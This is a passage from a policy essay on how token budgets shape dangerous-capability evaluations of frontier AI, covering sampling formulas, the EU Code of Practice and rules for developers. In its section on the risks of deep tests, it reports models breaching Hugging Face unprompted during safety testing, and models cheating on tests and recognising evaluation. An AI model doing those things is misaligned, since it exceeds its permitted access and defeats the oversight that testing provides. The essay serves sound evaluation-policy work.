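Cheap early rounds can eliminate the wrong candidate. This version of successive halving could even eliminate an agent untested if its runs were too expensive for the first round. Early rounds could also eliminate a model that gains a lot from long runs, so a safety evaluator should give every model at least a few long runs.

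### When to stop raising the budget

Within a single evaluation, the evaluator can give every run a small token limit, double the limit for unfinished runs, and stop when another doubling adds too little. McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off for weak growth, about 0.3 points per doubling, would work as the stopping rule.

Establishing that growth is so small takes many runs. If no run succeeds during the last doubling, the evaluator needs about 1,000 independent runs to be 95% confident that the true gain is below 0.3 points. With 60 runs, as in the FrontierMath set of 12 tasks, seeing no successes is compatible with a gain of almost 5 points over that doubling, equivalent to 16 points per tenfold increase.

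The rule also fails if the curve starts rising late. On the simulated network attack, the share of completed runs stays at zero from 1 million to 2 million tokens, so the evaluator would stop at the first check. A sensible rule would apply only after some runs have succeeded, or would measure partial progress instead of completed runs.

Srinivasan and Menzies found that stopping early when comparing agents can lead to worse choices. In one test on the software repairs, their rule stopped the evaluation once no candidate's predicted accuracy was likely to improve by more than a small amount. This cut use of the evaluation budget by 16 percentage points, but the share of acceptable choices fell from 76% to 61%.

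Counting how many runs reach the token limit gives a more reliable check. Raising the limit can change the outcome of only those runs, so the success rate can rise by at most their share. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments with feedback, that share was 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, 5.0% on FrontierMath and 13% on TerminalBench. The bound holds only if the scaffold and submission rules stay the same.

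AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to tell apart a model with low capability and one that had too few tokens, by checking whether the model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. The result of that check will also depend on the number of runs. If reach requires at least two successes in five runs, as in McFadyen and colleagues' study, a model with a 10% chance of success per run would meet that condition only 8% of the time. Several tasks could therefore become possible at a larger budget while the measured reach stayed flat. With 20 runs per task, the model would succeed at least twice 61% of the time.

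### A formula for mixing cheap and deep runs

When one measurement is cheap and another is accurate but expensive, survey statisticians can use two-phase sampling, also called double sampling, which Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977) explains. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator would run N tasks cheaply and choose n of them at random for a deep run. If the n tasks were easier than average in the cheap runs, the evaluator would lower the average of the deep results to correct for that, and raise it if they were harder.

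Let r be the correlation between cheap and deep results on the same task. For large samples,

variance of the estimate = variance of deep results × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

For a fixed total cost, the variance is smallest when

cheap runs per deep run = √[r²/(1 − r²) × cost ratio]

where the cost ratio is the cost of a deep run divided by the cost of a cheap one. If r is 0.8 and deep runs cost 20 times as much, the best mix is about six cheap runs per deep run. The variance is then about 39% lower than if the evaluator had spent everything on deep runs. If r is only 0.3, the mix is about 4% worse than deep runs alone. At this cost ratio, r has to exceed about 0.43 for the mix to help.

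Agent evaluations have an advantage over most surveys: a long run also records its result at every smaller budget, so the evaluator doesn't need to pay for separate cheap runs on the n tasks. This raises the saving at r = 0.8 from 39% to about 42%, and at r = 0.3 the mix is no longer worse than deep runs alone. The calculation assumes that agents work the same way under a short limit as at the start of a long run, an assumption METR has questioned.

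### How well do cheap runs predict deep ones?

If an early success still counts at the larger budget, the two success rates determine the correlation. With a rate of c in cheap runs and d in deep runs,

r² = c(1 − d) / [d(1 − c)]

Cheap runs are most useful when they already find a large share of the successes. In the example used throughout, the success rate is 34% with 2.5 million tokens and 47% with 50 million, so r is about 0.76 and the best mix of cheap and expensive runs lowers the variance by 36%. For AISI's hypothetical model, with success rates of 5% and 30%, r is only 0.35 and the best mix lowers the variance by about 2%. As the success rate of the cheap runs approaches zero, so does r.

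The following table gives the typical error in percentage points for the first case. It uses the same prices as before, $0.50 for a short run and $10 for a long one, and repeats two columns from the earlier comparison of run lengths.

| Total budget | Long runs only | Best single run length | Mix of long and short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 10.7 (12 long, 40 short) |
| $500 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 (41 long, 180 short) |
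| $2,000 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 (166 long, 680 short) |

A single intermediate length is still best on a small budget, and with only 12 long runs the true error of the mix would be somewhat higher than the formula suggests. At budgets of about $500 or more, the mix is as good or better. It also avoids the bias of short runs, while the best single length only reduces it, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the shape of the curve.

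The evaluator can do better still by not extending runs that have already succeeded. After giving every task a short run, the evaluator picks some of the failed runs at random and continues them to the full limit. The estimate is then

deep success rate = short success rate + share that failed × success rate of the continued runs

With $500, the evaluator could run 240 tasks for 2.5 million tokens each and continue 40 of the roughly 158 runs that fail. The typical error would be 4.8 points. Continuing every failed run would leave enough money for only 74 tasks, and the typical error would be 5.8 points.

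For this estimate to be valid, the evaluator must choose at random which failures to continue. Suppose the evaluator continued only the most promising failures and 40% of them succeeded, when only 20% of all failures would have succeeded if continued. The estimate would be 60% instead of 47%. The evaluator may give some tasks a higher chance of selection than others, but must then know each task's chance and weight the results accordingly.

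An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability has good reason to continue the most promising runs, because a single success matters more than an accurate average. One evaluation can both estimate the average and search for successes if the evaluator uses a random sample for the first, adds hand-picked runs for the second, and reports the two separately. The random sample also tests the evaluator's judgement, because it will include some tasks that looked hopeless in the cheap runs.

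## What should evaluation requirements for AI developers say?

Evaluators who spend their own money can change the balance between depth and breadth from one test to the next, but a regulator has to write that choice into a rule that developers can follow and outsiders can check. The rule also has to work when a developer would rather not find anything, because the developer usually pays for the tests and may have to delay a product if they go badly.

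### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet these obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

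The Code is fairly specific about breadth, but only about which risks to cover. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The appendix on evaluations doesn't specify how many tasks a developer needs for any of these.

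On depth, the Code calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. It mentions adjusting test-time compute (the compute a model uses while working on a task), scaffolds, tools and prompts, and training the model further. The developer must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have.

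Developers must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. These can be based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, test-time compute or wider user access. If the results are worrying, the developer must increase the "breadth and/or depth of assessment" or carry out a full assessment. The lighter tests are exempt from the elicitation standard. METR (2025) has published an example company framework based on the Code, with trigger points for both light and full evaluations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly distinguished automated "scalable evaluations" from more intensive "deep dives".

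The teams that carry out full evaluations must get "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is its only figure for the amount of testing. It sets no minimum in tokens, dollars or runs, so a developer and a regulator could disagree by a factor of ten about what is adequate.

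### An exemption based on cheap tests

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on a set of lightweight benchmarks.

This is risky if the benchmarks use small token budgets, because newer models often gain more from extra tokens. The Code partly protects against this by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error and by ruling out the exemption if the developer knows of a difference in capabilities that could materially increase the risk. But a developer who has run only short tests may not know of one. The exemption would be safer if the developer had to compare the two models at a large token budget on at least a few long tasks.

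### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation standard. One entry mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both are ways to adjust test-time compute, but five attempts at a question reveal little about what the model could do in one much longer attempt.

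Meta's 2026 reports are a better example of how extra compute can prompt a new assessment. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covered the original model, and Meta then published a separate report on a mode that reasons for longer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the extra reasoning improved dual-use capability, meaning knowledge or skill with both legitimate and harmful uses, but brought no qualitatively new chemical or biological risks. A later version became available to outside software developers, who could build their own scaffolds around it, so the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* took that possibility into account.

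Separate reports for separate products still don't provide a capability curve. Each product has its own typical level of compute, and someone who builds a scaffold for the model can let it work for much longer than any of Meta's own modes allow. Meta has promised that its safety reports will explain how it tested its models and where the evaluations fell short. That explanation would naturally include the largest budget tested and whether performance was still rising at that budget.

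Some developers instead define their thresholds by human effort. According to *metrics of model ability*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model, compares the model's performance on AI research tasks with what a person achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Such thresholds are easy to understand, but whether a model reaches one still depends on its budget for the task.

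### One model under five rules

The wording of a requirement can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that a developer must add safeguards once a model's time horizon on hacking tasks reaches eight hours at an 80% success rate. The developer has 100 suitable tasks and runs the model five times on each.

The model performs like the best ones in AISI's tests, with a horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per run and 14 hours at 50 million. If the horizon grows by about 57% with every doubling of the token limit, both between and beyond these points, it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens. Each run uses its whole limit and costs $2 per million tokens. This price is ten times that of AISI's deep runs in late 2025, to allow for more expensive models.

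| Requirement | Tokens per run | Cost | Horizon found | Eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million tokens per run | 10 million | $10,000 | 4.9 hours | missed |
| Test until the curve flattens | 1 billion, still rising | $1 million so far | 98 hours so far | found |
| Match an attacker who pays $10 per run | 5 million | $5,000 | 3.1 hours | missed |
| Screen cheaply, then test deeply if the horizon exceeds one hour | 2.5 million, then 50 million | $50,000 | 14 hours | found |
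| Publish the budget and curve, with no set level | 2.5 million, chosen by the developer | $2,500 | 2 hours | missed, but the curve is visibly rising |

The same model passes under some rules and fails under others, and the rules' costs vary 400-fold. Different numbers would change some of the verdicts, so how each rule can go wrong matters more than the verdicts themselves.

### A fixed minimum

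A minimum budget is easy to check and gives every developer the same target, but it has to be high enough for current models. The 10 million tokens in the table are four times AISI's standard limit and still less than half of what this model needs to reach the threshold.

The rule should also set a minimum token limit for each run. If it only sets a total of $50,000 per model, the developer can comply by making 10,000 runs of 2.5 million tokens each. That would measure a two-hour horizon very precisely, but it wouldn't show what the model could do with more tokens per run. The rule shouldn't set a minimum for tokens used, because developers would then have to keep agents busy after they had solved the task. Even with a large limit, a poor scaffold can use up the tokens and accomplish little. In the iPhone experiment, most of the money went on checking whether Apple had replied.

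A minimum set in dollars also keeps up better with what attackers can buy than one set in tokens. If prices fall ninefold, a $100 run becomes nine times as deep, while a 50-million-token run only becomes cheaper. The regulator would have to specify public list prices, though, because developers can run their own models for less.

Any single minimum budget will also waste money on tests like the medical conversations in the AISI study, where larger budgets added almost nothing. *metrics of model ability* accepts a single score as sufficient where extra spending barely changes it, so a rule could let developers stop early on tests where they have shown this.

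### Testing until the curve flattens

A rule that requires developers to test until the plateau adapts to each model and doesn't need to set a number. But the model in the example never reaches a plateau. At a billion tokens per run, the developer has spent $1 million and the horizon is still growing by 57% per doubling. The developer could sensibly have stopped once the horizon passed the eight-hour threshold.

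A model that stays below the threshold creates the opposite problem, because the developer then wants the curve to flatten and controls many of the settings that determine whether it does. McFadyen and colleagues found that giving models feedback on their answers can change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of six models had levelled off by the largest budget without feedback, but only four had with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it, so a regulator couldn't just require whichever condition gives the steeper curve.

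Rules for ending a run have a similar effect. In the same experiments, a second model stopped any agent that submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 94% of runs on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro, so the token limit hardly mattered. A stricter rule would probably have made the curves flatten sooner. A developer could also use tasks that are too easy. If the longest task takes a person six hours, the model's score will level off before anyone can tell whether its horizon is eight hours.

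A plateau rule therefore needs accompanying rules on the scaffold, feedback and task difficulty. It also needs a maximum budget, or there will be no limit on what developers must spend when their models keep improving.

### Matching an attacker's budget

Matching an attacker's effort has the clearest connection to harm, and the EU Code already includes a version of this idea. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti argues that the threat model should include an attacker's spending. A model that looks safe in a limited test may not be safe against someone who tries many versions of a prompt, uses other models to improve them and spends more where progress looks likely. He recommends assessing risk at several levels of attacker effort and stating those levels in any claim that a model is safe.

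The difficulty is deciding how much money the attacker can afford to spend. Under the Code, developers write their own risk scenarios, so a developer can choose an attacker with little money. The Code's glossary sets a more demanding standard, but for protecting developers' systems from intruders. It describes about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Most of that money would go on staff, since ten people working full-time for four months cost $768,000 at Ord's figure of $120 an hour.

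Suppose such a group has $100,000 left for compute. In the example, that pays for 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each. The attacker can spend all of it on one target, but a developer would have to spend $10 million to match that on all 100 tasks.

Even that would prove surprisingly little if every run failed. If the developer makes as many attempts as the attacker can afford and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's chance of at least one success is still 95%. To bring the bound down to 50%, the developer needs

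log(0.05) / log(0.5) ≈ 4.3

times as many failed runs as the attacker can make. That is 4,300 runs, or $430,000 for one task. Developers can't realistically rule out rare successes by repetition alone, so they also need to read the logs of the failed runs.

The table's 80% horizon does not show this problem. For attackers who can retry freely, a rule should instead require Irregular's measure, the cost per success on individual tasks.

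An attacker's budget also buys more each year. The $10 attacker in the table can afford 5 million tokens per run today and reaches a horizon of 3.1 hours. If the price of the same performance falls ninefold in a year, $10 will then buy the equivalent of 45 million tokens, and the attacker will reach 13 hours. The model would cross the eight-hour threshold after about eight months without getting any better. The EU Code already tells developers to review their frameworks in light of how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. Applying the same period to an attacker's budget would mean testing with nine times as many tokens as the attacker can afford now.

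The value of an attack can be a better guide than the attacker's budget. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that information about a single zero-day, a software flaw its makers don't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. If a model could find a comparable flaw for less, someone would have a financial reason to pay for the compute. At $100 per run, $50,000 buys 500 attempts. Not every dangerous capability has a market price, but where one exists, developers have less freedom to assume an attacker budget that suits them.

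### Screening first and testing deeply on a trigger

Screening saves money when a developer tests many versions of a model. Suppose the developer in the example screens 20 versions a year at $2,500 each, and three of them need deep tests. If the deep tests continue the screening runs, the total is $192,500, compared with $1 million for testing all 20 deeply.

The saving depends on setting the trigger low enough to catch models whose horizons are underestimated by short runs. In AISI's data, the larger budget made the best models' horizons seven times as long, so a model at the eight-hour threshold would show a horizon of about 69 minutes in the screening. A one-hour trigger would only just catch that model, and it would miss a new model whose horizon was 40 minutes in short runs and 8 hours in long ones, a twelvefold difference. A developer should therefore recalculate the difference for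 each generation of models by testing some versions deeply even when they don't meet the trigger.

The developer may also set the trigger too high, or train the model on tasks like those in the screening without changing what it could do with more effort. The EU Code reduces this risk by requiring a full assessment before release, whatever the earlier results. But that assessment comes late if the developer already uses the model internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in the Axios article that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the trigger points during development matter as much as the assessment before release, and the elicitation standard should apply to at least some of them.

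### Disclosure without a set level

Requiring developers to publish their budgets and results adds little work and leaves them free to use new methods. In the example, a developer who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have to publish a curve that rises from 1.1 hours at 1 million tokens to 2 hours at 2.5 million. Anyone could extend that curve and see that it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens, which they couldn't do with only a single score of two hours.

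McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to go beyond a curve and show whether extra compute improves reach, reliability or efficiency. They also want evaluators to document the rules on submissions, feedback and parallel attempts, and to justify them based on the kind of user or attacker the test represents. For comparisons between model generations, especially near safety thresholds, they recommend testing every model across the same wide range of budgets.

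Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar proposal for company safety policies in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. He argues that single scores obscure trends relevant to safety, and proposes measuring performance against compute and updating benchmarks and preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic use with large amounts of compute. According to notes on a lecture he gave at Stanford, published as *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, the budget evaluators consider should include parallel attempts and long-running scaffolds. The notes also caution that repeated attempts may make the same mistake, so a hundred of them can be worth much less than a hundred independent ones.

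For a danger threshold, the most useful number may be the cost at which the model reaches it. *metrics of model ability* calls this "expenditure at a fixed score". In the example, it is about $42 per run. If the model never reaches the threshold, the developer would instead publish the largest amount it tried. A regulator can compare either figure directly with an attacker's budget, which is harder to do with a benchmark score.

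Developers can satisfy a disclosure requirement with very shallow tests. They can publish a curve that ends at 2.5 million tokens, admit that it is still rising and release the model anyway. Readers may also extend a curve too far, because progress can slow in longer experiments, as it did in Liu and colleagues' work. For the most dangerous capabilities, publishing the cheapest way to get a success would help attackers, so developers should give those details to a regulator instead. The EU Code already requires developers to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, how they carried out their assessments.

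### Time and access for outside evaluators

Evaluators can't make full use of a large budget if they have too little time with a model or too little access to it. Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and reached its usage cap before they could finish a thorough evaluation.

The time allowed for an evaluation can reverse its conclusion, even with the same evaluators and the same money. Suppose the connection in the example allows 2 million tokens a minute and four groups share it equally. In five days, each group can use 3.6 billion tokens. Spread over 500 runs, that is 7.2 million tokens per run and a horizon of about 4 hours, well below the threshold. In 28 days, which is 20 business days with the runs continuing at weekends, each run could have 40 million tokens and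 the horizon would be about 12 hours, above the threshold.

With only five days, the evaluators could run each of the 100 tasks once instead of repeating them, which would give each run 36 million tokens. The estimated horizon would be about 11 hours, with a wider margin of error, but this would be more useful than a precise estimate that is far too low.

Even twenty business days may be too short for the longest tests. One attempt at a large program in Epoch AI's MirrorCode took 19 days. An evaluator could start several such runs at once, but wouldn't have time to inspect the first result, fix a fault in the set-up and repeat the run before the deadline. A better rule would base the minimum time on the length of the tests, for example by allowing enough time to do at least two of the longest runs in succession and analyze the results.

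The EU Code addresses much of what evaluators complain about by requiring adequate time, compute and access, including access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. It isn't clear whether the testers who spoke to Axios were working under the Code. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. Depending on a company's goodwill makes it harder for evaluators to insist on more time.

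The Code has a gap here too. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators if they can't secure any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Qualified evaluators might all refuse a developer who offers three days of access on a shared connection. A regulator should therefore look at the terms the developer offered before deciding that its efforts were reasonable.

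Some evaluators also can't afford good tasks. Canal's company was asked to build a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark. The new version would require previously unknown flaws in real software. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, while running 20 tasks five times each at $100 per run would cost $10,000. A rule that guarantees money only for compute wouldn't help much with a test like this.

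### The case against deep testing requirements

The cost of compute is a weak objection for the largest developers. The deep test in the example costs $50,000, so four equally expensive tests, one for each risk named in the EU Code, would cost $200,000. That excludes the cost of building the tasks, which developers could share. The Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would also make their results easier to compare.

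Smaller developers have a stronger case, because a test costs the same whoever pays for it. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that the Act's threshold for training compute, 10^25 floating-point operations, may soon cover hundreds of models. They ask the Commission to keep the obligations focused on the frontier. Otherwise, small companies could have to pay for deep tests of abilities that have been widely available for a year. The Code calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but a small company can still have a dangerous model. It would make more sense to reduce the requirement for models clearly behind the frontier than for companies with few staff.

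A full assessment can also delay releases. If it takes four weeks, a company that finishes a new model every two months would have one waiting for release almost half the time. Much of the assessment could happen during other release preparations, or during training if evaluators get early versions. But the model can change after evaluators test an early version, and they would need to replace any results that no longer apply.

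Critics can also fairly object to measuring abilities that nobody would pay to use. A financially motivated attacker won't spend $200,000 on a successful attack that earns $50,000. This is a good argument against testing to the plateau in every case, but it doesn't justify testing only at ordinary users' budgets, because a ninefold fall in prices over a year would cut the attack's cost to about $22,000. The objection also doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money.

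Deep tests can be dangerous because they give a model tools, time and often fewer safeguards, in an environment that may not contain it. OpenAI's models, acting on their own, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their safety. Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its makers, and that models increasingly cheat in tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. A rule that requires longer runs should therefore also require secure test environments and enough staff to read the logs, even though this leaves less money for the runs.

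### What to do when the answer is still unclear

Many evaluations will end while the curve is still rising but the model hasn't reached the threshold. None of the five rules specifies what should happen then. A requirement could make the necessary depth depend on what the developer wants to claim.

To claim that a model is below a danger threshold, the developer would have to test it at the budget of a plausible attacker, allowing for a year of falling prices. The developer would also have to publish how many runs ended at the token limit, since those runs might have succeeded with more tokens. A developer who can't show that the model is below the threshold, or doesn't want to pay for the testing, would have to assume that the model has crossed it and add the corresponding safeguards.

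Meta has already done something like this for chemical and biological risks. When it tested Muse Spark Contemplating without safeguards, it couldn't rule out a high level of risk. Meta applied the safeguards it had developed for the original model and concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

In the example, the developer could stop after the $2,500 screening and add the safeguards, or spend $50,000 on a deep test to find out whether they are needed. The test would show that this model needs them, but it might show that a weaker model doesn't, and the developer could then release that model with fewer restrictions. This gives developers a commercial reason to test deeply, which none of the other rules provides. Small companies that can't afford the deep test could add the safeguards instead.

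The arrangement only works if the safeguards are effective, and checking that also takes testing. It does little for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can remove most of its safeguards. And if every developer assumes the worst and skips the deep tests, nobody will find out how far past the threshold the models are or how quickly they are improving. A government that wants early warning would still have to pay for some deep evaluations itself, or require the leading developers to allow them.
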